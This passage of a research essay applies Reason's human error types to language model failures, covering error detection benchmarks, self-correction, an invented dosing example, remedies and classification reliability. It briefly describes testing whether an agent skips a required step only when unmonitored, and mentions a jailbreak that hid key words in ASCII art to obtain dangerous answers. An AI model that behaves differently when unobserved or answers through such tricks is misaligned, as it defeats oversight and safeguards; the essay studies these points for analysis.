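| The pilot who made it | 31 | 3 | 12 |
| The other pilot | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Air traffic control | 96 | 17 | 6 |
| Other ground staff | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In the reports, pilots caught half of their own knowledge-based mistakes but only 19 per cent of their skill-based errors, which reverses Reason's order. Selective reporting probably explains much of this. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report, and many reports exist only because a controller saw a violation. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how often pilots catch each type of error.

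Alexander suggests that a pilot who applies a familiar rule is confident and doesn't look for contrary evidence, whereas one who is improvising is unsure and keeps checking. This is a plausible explanation for the gap between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes, but it rests on 15 mistakes that pilots caught on their own. Selection is another possible explanation, though a less obvious one.

Among errors noticed by someone in the cockpit, the most common cue also varied by level. It was a routine check for skill-based errors (43 per cent) and the outcome of an action for knowledge-based mistakes (41 per cent). With only 17 knowledge-based mistakes in the comparison, the differences between levels were not statistically significant.

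### Why a slip is easier to notice

Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain the usual order by what a person can compare their action with. Someone who means to make coffee but makes tea has not done what they intended, and may notice while reaching for the tea or on tasting it. Someone who boils the water before pouring it into the coffee machine, believing the machine works that way, has done what they intended, so they can discover the mistake only from the result or from another person.

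Omissions are an exception among errors of execution. People find them harder to notice than any other error because a missing action produces nothing to compare with the intention.

Similarly, a pilot who mishears a clearance and flies to the wrong altitude sees the aircraft doing what the pilot thinks it should. The controller can see the error because they know both the altitude assigned and the altitude flown.

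A bad result doesn't always reveal a mistake either, because the person has to recognise it as bad. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, argue that people catch slips by comparing results with their expectations, but that this doesn't explain how they catch mistakes, since the expectations may be wrong too. On their account, a surprising result can bring to mind the knowledge needed to judge it. But a person can have that knowledge and fail to recall it when it is needed.

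Outside observers notice mistakes more readily than slips, whereas the reverse is true of people checking their own work. *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy* (Bove, 2002) describes an experiment by Wioland and Doireau in which pilots watched a film of a routine flight and tried to spot the crew's errors. The pilots found few, and most of those were mistakes. They couldn't see what the crew had intended, so they had little basis for recognising a slip. A reviewer who sees only a model's final answer is in much the same position.

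### What a model can compare its work with

A written plan is the closest thing a language model has to an intention it can check its output against. If the model has written that it will round to two decimal places, it can later compare each figure with that statement. Slips should therefore be easier to notice when there is a written plan than when the model answers directly and has only the question to check against.

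However, a plan can't reveal its own faults, and a test based on the same misunderstanding can't reveal them either. Suppose a question asks for 17 times 24 in base 9, but a model multiplies in base 10 and gets 408. If it checks the answer by dividing 408 by 24 in base 10, it gets 17, so the wrong answer appears correct. *Behind Human Error* (1994) calls a wrong intention a kind of common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Someone with the wrong intention omits the right actions and takes others that suit the situation they think they are in.

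Tools can check a model's output against an external standard. A compile error stops the model much as a wrong key stops someone at a door. The Lean proof checker rejects any invalid step, whether it came from a slip or a mistake, but it checks only the theorem as written. If a model mistranslated the conjecture into Lean, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Noticing an error may not lead to correcting it. In Anthropic's triangle example, the model repeatedly noticed that its answer was wrong but still gave it at the end. Experiments should therefore record detection and correction separately.

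### Finding errors in long reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models detect different types of error. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 chains of thought by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain has about 4,400 tokens in 16 sections. People with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors and explained each error. Other models then had to find all the faulty sections.

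The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57 per cent of the faulty sections, but only 37 per cent of the sections it flagged were faulty. It averaged 41 per cent on a measure that combines the two rates. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 27 per cent on the same measure, so training in long reasoning had not made it better at finding errors. Most models also did worse on longer chains of reasoning.

Most models recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 per cent on the first and 23 per cent on the second. Reason's account predicts this order if calculation errors are slips and strategy errors are mistakes. But a calculation error can come from a bad rule, and a strategy error can be either rule-based or knowledge-based. The result therefore offers some support for a difference between execution and planning, but no evidence about the rule-based level.

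DeltaBench also concerns one model reading another's work, and the human evidence from the flight film would suggest the opposite order for that case. The results may differ because DeltaBench's critics could see the whole written chain, including any plan, while the pilots watching the film had to guess what the crew intended.

The annotators also judged that about two-thirds of the models' attempts to reconsider their own work had not led to the right answer. The models probably correct themselves better than that figure suggests, because the team used automatic checks to select chains that were likely to contain errors. A chain in which the model fixed a slip and finished correctly was less likely to be included, just as a slip that a pilot fixes at once doesn't reach the incident database.

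DeltaBench dates from February 2025, so its scores are too old to describe current models. He, Li and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) as evidence that self-correction is difficult without outside feedback. That paper appeared before reasoning models, so its title is not a claim about them.

Later experiments suggest that mistakes can survive long reasoning. On Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, Qwen3-235B nearly always registered the changed condition but usually failed to act on it. Jang and colleagues did not measure how often the model caught its slips, so their result can't show whether slips or mistakes are caught more often.

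### Whether a second model helps

All three models that wrote the DeltaBench chains were better at finding errors in other models' work than in their own. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36 per cent lower on its own chains. Part of this gap may come from the mix of errors rather than from R1 being unable to see its own. Calculation errors, the easiest to spot, made up only 3 per cent of R1's errors, compared with 18 per cent of QwQ's, so R1 had fewer easy errors to find when it reviewed its own work.

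A fair comparison would hold the error constant. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) does this by comparing a model's own errors with the same errors presented as someone else's.

Even a different model may share the first one's rules. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them. Developers train on overlapping collections of public text, so if many web pages apply a formula without stating its limits, models from several companies may learn to misapply it in the same way. Slips should overlap less, because they depend partly on the random choice of tokens in each run.

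For example, the three models that gave the same wrong answer to the Scrum question about the Product Owner come from three different companies, and any one of them would probably have agreed with another's answer if asked to review it. This is only one question, though, and human practitioners may well give the same answer.

Suppose a model applies a wrong rule to each of 10 questions, and a second model detects each mistake unless it has the same wrong rule. The second model would catch nine mistakes if it shared the rule on one question, but only four if it shared the rule on six. To estimate this overlap, researchers could count how often the two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On questions with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. A higher rate would show that their errors are related, although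 one especially plausible wrong option could cause this even if the models shared no training.

An outsider with the same training can still notice errors. Bove cites a study by Cooper and colleagues of handovers between anaesthetists during operations. The newcomer has much the same training, but the handovers did more good than harm. The newcomers, who had not yet settled on an explanation of what was happening, often discovered errors.

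When a language model settles too early on a wrong picture of an unfamiliar problem, a fresh copy of the same model would probably catch the error if given the problem without the earlier reasoning. The copy would probably be much less likely to catch a rule-based mistake, because it learned the same rule. A model with different training might catch both kinds of error.

The reviewer also has to get the first model to correct the error. In a British air traffic incident that Bove describes, a controller mistakenly told an aircraft at 28,000 feet to maintain 31,000, which put it in conflict with another aircraft. A colleague saw the first aircraft climbing and told the controller. The controller, who had just spoken to the pilot, replied that the aircraft wasn't on the frequency, and acted only after repeated warnings from two colleagues. Two models working together could fail in the same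 way, and a log of only the final answer would not show that one of them had been right.

### What a direct test would need

Nobody has yet shown that the human order for noticing and correcting errors holds for language models across all three levels. DeltaBench supports part of that order, and the human studies disagree about where rule-based mistakes fall in it.

In a direct test, researchers would have to label each error by type before measuring detection, because an analyst who knows that the model caught an error may be more inclined to call it a slip. They could collect slips from tasks with a supplied plan, rule-based mistakes from altered versions of familiar problems, and knowledge-based mistakes from invented systems such as the one with columns worth 1, 7 and 30. They would also need to match the errors for length and for how much they change the answer, since a large discrepancy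 is easier to notice whatever its cause.

The model would then review each piece of work, presented both as its own and as someone else's, with and without an outside test. A fresh copy of the model and a differently trained model would review the same work. The work should include correct solutions, because a model that objects to everything would appear to catch every error. Researchers should also count errors that the model fixes before it gives an answer, or they will miss the slips it handles best.

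Researchers would need about 150 independent errors of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the human one, between 86 and 73 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 3,500 of each type to distinguish 73 from 70 per cent.

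## Assigning an actual failure to an error type and choosing a remedy

An analyst usually starts with one wrong answer and a log of how the model produced it. The log matters because Reason's types depend on how an error came about. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that people do much of their planning away from the spreadsheet, so a faulty plan may leave few traces in the finished file. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Rasmussen's categories came from detailed observation of experienced people at work, and examining a finished product can't replace that observation.

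Someone studying a language model's failure can at least run the model again. The procedure below has six checks: ruling out a violation, judging the plan, testing the model's knowledge separately, repeating the run, altering the familiar features, and removing or extending the reasoning.

### Ruling out a violation

Violations come first because they need a different kind of remedy, such as changing what the model gains by breaking the rule. *OntoPret* (2025), a scheme for helping machines interpret human behaviour, makes the same distinction for people, because a machine has to tell a slip from a deliberate departure before it can respond well.

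As with intentions, the analyst needs an observable substitute for deliberateness. An agent's ability to recite a rule is not enough, because the agent may have broken the rule without seeing that it applied. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) measures two gaps in agents, one between knowing about a risk and recognising it in a particular case, and another between recognising it and acting on it.

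A better sign of a violation is that the departure depends on what the model stands to gain. Suppose an agent should look up a patient's kidney function before it sets a dose, but skips the lookup. In half of the runs, the analyst can tell the agent that a program will check for the lookup. If the agent does the lookup in those runs and skips it only in the others, the behaviour looks like a violation. But the notice also reminds the agent of the step, which could prevent a lapse. A third set of runs should therefore mention the lookup without mentioning a check.

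The chain of thought is conclusive only if it includes an explicit intention to skip the step. The absence of a stated intention is weak evidence that there was none, as Google's training run with the misplaced penalty showed. If the tests don't distinguish between the two explanations, the analyst should record a possible violation and continue.

### Judging the plan and the knowledge behind it

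A failure is a slip or a lapse if the model departed from a sound plan, and a mistake if the plan itself was unsound. These labels apply only if editing the plan changes the output. Asking the model for a plan afterwards shows what it would plan now, which may differ from what it did.

The third check separates rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones. The analyst asks for the relevant fact or rule in a fresh conversation, without the original problem. If the model gives it correctly but didn't use it in its plan, the failure was probably a rule-based mistake. If the model can't give it, the failure is more like that of Reason's junior doctor, who had never heard that kidney disease affects the dose.

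The question should not give away the answer, so "Which weight should the dose use, and why?" is better than "Should this patient's dose use adjusted weight?" Even then, a correct reply shows only that the model can produce the rule when asked.

### Changing the run

The analyst can repeat the run and look for the patterns described earlier. Occasional scattered errors suggest slips, one recurring wrong answer suggests a rule-based mistake, and frequent scattered errors suggest a knowledge-based mistake. Strong habits can also make slips recur, so the analyst needs other evidence too.

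The fifth check is to reword the problem so that it no longer looks familiar but needs the same calculation. If accuracy rises sharply, familiarity was causing the error, and the plan shows whether the model chose the wrong rule or slipped into a habit later. If accuracy stays low, the model probably lacks something it needs.

With agents, the misleading pattern may come from a skill file. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) compares failed runs with reference runs of the same task. In one failed run, the agent reported a bare ratio where the task required a percentage. The reference run kept the percentage, which pointed to the skill file as the cause of what looks like an arithmetic slip.

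Finally, the analyst runs the problem without written reasoning and then with a larger reasoning allowance. If accuracy holds up without the reasoning, the written steps contributed little to the answer. If accuracy improves, the steps were probably carrying out an unsuitable procedure. If the larger allowance fixes the error, that suggests the model needed more steps or a chance to check its work. If the model still keeps reaching the same wrong answer, that suggests a rule-based error.

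### A dosing calculation run 20 times

In this constructed case, the drug, the rules and all the counts are invented. The daily dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the model gets it wrong for four patients:

- An ordinary patient weighs 80 kg and needs 400 mg. The model answers 4,000.
- A heavy patient weighs 120 kg, against an ideal weight of 70 kg. The standard reference says to use the ideal weight plus 40 per cent of the excess, which is 90 kg, so the dose is 450 mg. The model answers 600.
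- A patient who weighs 80 kg is connected to a new blood filter. The filter takes up 30 per cent of each dose before the drug can act, and later returns a third of that. The patient keeps 80 per cent, so the dose has to be 400 / 0.8, or 500 mg. The model answers 520.
- A child's scanned chart gives a weight of 44 pounds, about 20 kg, so the dose is 100 mg. The model answers 220.

The model gains nothing from a wrong dose, and announcing a check makes no difference, so the analyst sets violations aside. The remaining checks give these results:

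| Runs out of 20 | Ordinary | Heavy | Filter | Pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | 20 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| States the relevant fact when asked separately | 20 | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| Right when repeated | 18 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Most common wrong answer | 1 of 2 | 16 of 17 | 4 of 16 | 11 of 11 |
| Right when reworded | 19 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Right without written reasoning | 15 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Right with more reasoning | 20 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

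The error with the ordinary patient is a slip, because the plan was always sound and the two wrong answers, 40 and 4,000, had the decimal point in different wrong places.

The model made a rule-based mistake with the heavy patient. It knew about adjusted weight but usually planned to multiply by the full weight. The reworded prompt gave the ideal weight and the 50 kg excess without stating the total, so there was no single weight to multiply by. With that prompt, the model got 16 right.

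The filter problem produced a knowledge-based mistake. The model seldom worked out how much of each dose the patient keeps, and its wrong answers included 400, 440, 480, 520 and 571. Rewriting the problem to be about a water tank did not help. More reasoning raised the score from 4 to 7, but this could easily be chance. With 20 runs in each condition, the score would have to rise from 4 to 11 for the probability of so large a difference arising by chance to fall below 5 per cent under Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions.

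The child's case fits none of the types. A sound plan points to a slip, and eleven identical wrong answers point to a rule or a strong habit, but in that case rewording should have made a difference. The analyst should leave the type undetermined and change something else, such as typing the weight instead of supplying the scan. If the model then gets every run right, it was misreading the chart, which is closer to a broken sensor than to any of Reason's types.

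All this requires 100 runs per failure, which take little compute for a short calculation but may be impractical for an agent that works for a day.

### Matching remedies to types

Each type suggests different remedies, and some have much better evidence from language models than others:

| Type | Remedies | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | Repetition, automatic checks, instructions restated at the point of use | Voting worked on the Hanoi moves but barely helped with running totals |
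| Rule-based mistakes | Training on altered cases, warnings of exceptions | Hints gave modest gains on altered problems; little direct evidence on training |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | Better information, outside review | Supplying facts helps; reviewers miss many errors and raise false alarms |

For the ordinary patient, a majority vote among three independent runs would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. A program that rejected doses outside 100 to 1,000 mg would catch both wrong answers. Neither remedy would work for the heavy patient, because most runs agree on the wrong dose, 600 mg, which passes the range check.

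A warning to check which weight applies would be more promising there, but the analyst should also test it on ordinary patients, in case the model starts adjusting their weights unnecessarily. For the filter, the prompt could state that the patient keeps 80 per cent of each dose, or a pharmacist could review the answer.

As a related remedy, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* suggests that people who write skill files keep the task's requirements separate from examples and defaults. In one case, an example showed how to set three options for a document search but not the model's parameters. The agent followed the example and left out the parameters, although the task required them. Of the 125 confirmed failures, 36 were omissions of something required. The remedy is sensible, and these failures show why it might be needed, but they don't show that it works.

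*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from published tests of remedies. Having the model run its arithmetic as Python code removed most arithmetic errors. Constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that keep the output in a valid format, eliminated format violations. Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, strongly reduced fabricated facts. The errors that remained after each remedy mostly belonged to other categories.

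This supports the idea that remedies are specific to certain errors, although those tests did not sort errors into Reason's types. A calculator will fix a slip in 5 × 80, but it won't help if the model multiplies 5 by the wrong weight.

Arbuzov and colleagues express the value of a set of remedies as

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* × max<sub>*j*</sub> *r<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of errors of kind *i*, and *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the fraction of them that remedy *j* removes. Only the best remedy for each kind counts. Suppose half of a model's dosing errors are slips, 30 per cent are rule-based and 20 per cent are knowledge-based. A vote that removes 90 per cent of the slips and 20 per cent of the knowledge-based mistakes eliminates 49 per cent of all errors. A calculator that removes 80 per cent of the slips adds nothing to this, but a warning that removes 80 per cent of the rule-based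 mistakes raises the total to 73 per cent. In practice a calculator might catch a few slips that the vote misses, so the formula somewhat understates the value of overlapping remedies.

### How consistently people apply the levels

The procedure is useful only if two analysts would usually reach the same answer. Evidence from human errors gives limited reassurance.

*Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions* (Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) used a scheme that sorts human causes by Rasmussen's levels and also covers technical and organisational causes. Two junior researchers independently coded 992 Dutch incidents and agreed on 73.5 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would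 have produced about 30 per cent agreement. The team had already excluded 186 reports that contained too little information to identify a cause.

This is moderate agreement, but it barely shows whether coders can tell the three levels apart. The coders classified only two of the 932 human causes as slips and none as knowledge-based. The other categories they used, such as verification and coordination, all belong to the rule-based level in that scheme. They counted selecting the wrong box in an electronic record as a verification error, although by Reason's definition it looks like a slip.

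Haar (2013), in *Developing of a qualitative classification method for usability errors after Rasmussen*, tested the levels more directly. Three raters used a decision scheme to sort problems that people had while using a product, but the results did not give enough evidence that the scheme was reliable. Haar found no systematic flaw in the scheme and concluded that the raters lacked information, above all about what the user had intended. This was a small bachelor's project, but the plan check is meant to supply that same information.

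The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which accident investigators use, is related to these schemes and is the best tested. *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds, 2005) compared ten error models and taxonomies and found measured agreement between raters only for HFACS. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes of accidents after a two-day course, and concluded that the system was reliable. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) found that most of 14 earlier papers reported acceptable reliability.

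Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS and helped write both of the last two studies, so more independent tests would be useful. An acceptable overall agreement figure can also hide poor agreement on individual categories. More importantly, telling rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones is the hardest part of using the three levels. HFACS groups both as decision errors, so these studies can't show that people do this reliably.

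### Objections to the levels, and their use in prevention

Some critics think the theory behind the levels is weak. It treats behaviour as the product of rules stored in the head, which nobody can observe directly, and it needs a knowledge-based level because no finite set of rules could cover every situation. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar criticism of the concept of human error in general, that it is a "folk model" which infers causes without specifying a mechanism.

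This objection is somewhat weaker for language models, because researchers can alter a model's internal states and rerun the same problem. But researchers still can't assume that every consistent behaviour comes from a stored rule.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues object on more practical grounds that error is a symptom, so naming it should begin an investigation. If operators keep confusing switches A and B, calling the error a "slip" explains more than saying "they confused the switches", but the investigator still has to ask what made the slip likely. Woods and colleagues also warn that people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly, even though careful work can have a bad outcome and poor work often does no harm.

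Read and colleagues give an example from the Second World War. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that pilots landing the B-17 bomber were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps, because the two switches were identical and side by side. He attached a small rubber wheel to the wheel switch and a wedge to the flap switch. Pilots at every skill level made errors with cockpit controls, so more training would have been a poor remedy.

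An agent with two similarly named tools could have the same problem. A vote might reduce the errors, but renaming one of the tools would take less compute and probably work better.

The argument for the levels is that they have helped people find such changes. Read and colleagues criticize the concept of human error, but they credit error models with helping people learn from accidents and near misses and design systems that tolerate error. For example, an Australian study of aircraft maintenance, published by the ATSB, found that most of the human errors in its incidents were rule-based mistakes, many of them involving mistaken assumptions, and that about a third of the incidents involved slips or lapses. It then suggested safety actions to reduce such errors. This doesn't prove that the actions worked, but reminders to concentrate are plainly not enough in a workshop where people act on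 mistaken assumptions.

For language models, this practical defence is the stronger one. The levels are worth using if they help an analyst choose a better remedy, even if they turn out to be a poor theory of what happens inside the network.

### Classifications drawn from model failures

A rival approach starts from models' own failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built the categories in ErrorAtlas from failures across many models and datasets, and these categories mostly describe what is wrong with an answer. Such descriptions are already useful. On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44 per cent of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as miscounting or leaving out a required element.

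A single failure category can contain different types of error. For example, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present both of the following failures as incomplete responses. In one, a model had to solve *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer. This looks like a lapse, because the model had already found the missing answers. In the other, someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains, and the model named the active ingredient but then described the drug's medical use instead of listing the other ingredients. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question, and telling the model to check its work would probably not fix it.

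ErrorAtlas's labels are only moderately stable. A second language model preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen alternative 92 per cent of the time, though chance alone would give 50 per cent. The team also reworded the instructions for analysing individual failures and read 100 of the resulting pairs of labels, of which 25 named different errors. ErrorAtlas labels only the first major error, so it would miss a slip that followed a faulty plan.

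Arbuzov and colleagues explain why such categories may not be causes. They distinguish individual failures, the categories researchers observe, the hidden failure modes behind them, and the interventions engineers can make. The observed categories only roughly indicate the hidden modes, and nobody has independently measured how well they do so. Reason's types are an attempt to name the hidden modes, which makes them potentially more useful but harder to assign.

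A study of a working system gives some reason to classify failures by cause rather than by location. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined 22 failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In every case, the system's automatic checks had reported no problem. Wu first sorted the failures by where they occurred, but abandoned this because it had no predictive value. The same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so Wu sorted the failures by mechanism instead, into five classes. A defence against one mechanism could then protect many jobs at once.

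Even so, in a review of 15 of the incidents, the system's rule-based audits had prevented none beforehand, though they could block 87 per cent from happening again. People reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures. Wu and an AI collaborator sorted the incidents, all from a single system, without independent raters.

In four of the 22 incidents, a model turned bad input into a convincing story. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page where the model expected industry news, and the model wrote a report about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. In Reason's terms, this is close to a knowledge-based mistake, because the model worked from a wrong picture of the situation. The most useful remedy, though, was to keep error messages out of the input. Eight other incidents involved skipped deployment steps or faulty diagnostic tools, so classifying the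 model's answers would have missed their causes. This is good evidence for Woods and colleagues' point about symptoms.

None of these studies tests whether Reason's types predict more than the newer categories. The two probably predict different things. "Computation error" suggests giving the model a calculator, while "slip" or "rule-based mistake" suggests whether the error will recur and whether a vote will help. Researchers could compare them directly by labeling several hundred failures both ways, trying the same remedies on all of them, and checking which labels better predicted what worked on held-out failures. If Reason's types added nothing, the 100 runs per failure would be hard to justify.

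### Whether AI mistakes are a different kind

Classifying models' failures by human error types would be misguided if their mistakes had little in common with people's. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Language models' mistakes, they write, are spread more evenly across topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models are also as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

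The essay gives no measurements for this, and later evidence counts against the claim about clustering. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a disproportionate number of factual errors in health questions, more than in history. In Google's exam of easy questions, most wrong answers came from visual perception. Confidence also doesn't distinguish models from people very well, because a person who misapplies a familiar rule is often confident.

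The essay is more persuasive about how strange the mistakes can look. Strong models still miss a few questions that almost anyone could answer. Schneier and Sanders also describe researchers who got models to answer dangerous questions by writing key words as ASCII art, a trick that would not fool a person.

A strange mistake can still belong to a familiar type. Reason's strong-but-wrong errors follow whatever has been frequent in the past, which for a model means its training text. An answer that looks bizarre to a person may therefore follow a pattern that is common in that text. Schneier and Sanders describe something like this when they note that models tend to guess common place names, such as "America", when the right answer is more exotic. People can't apply their own sense of which situations are familiar to a model, so they will often be wrong about where its errors will occur.

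Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This is good advice for slips. For rule-based mistakes, whether it helps depends on what changes between versions. Given twenty paraphrases of the heavy patient's case that all stated the weight as 120 kg, the model would probably still answer 600 most of the time, but it might not if a version stated the ideal weight and the excess separately.
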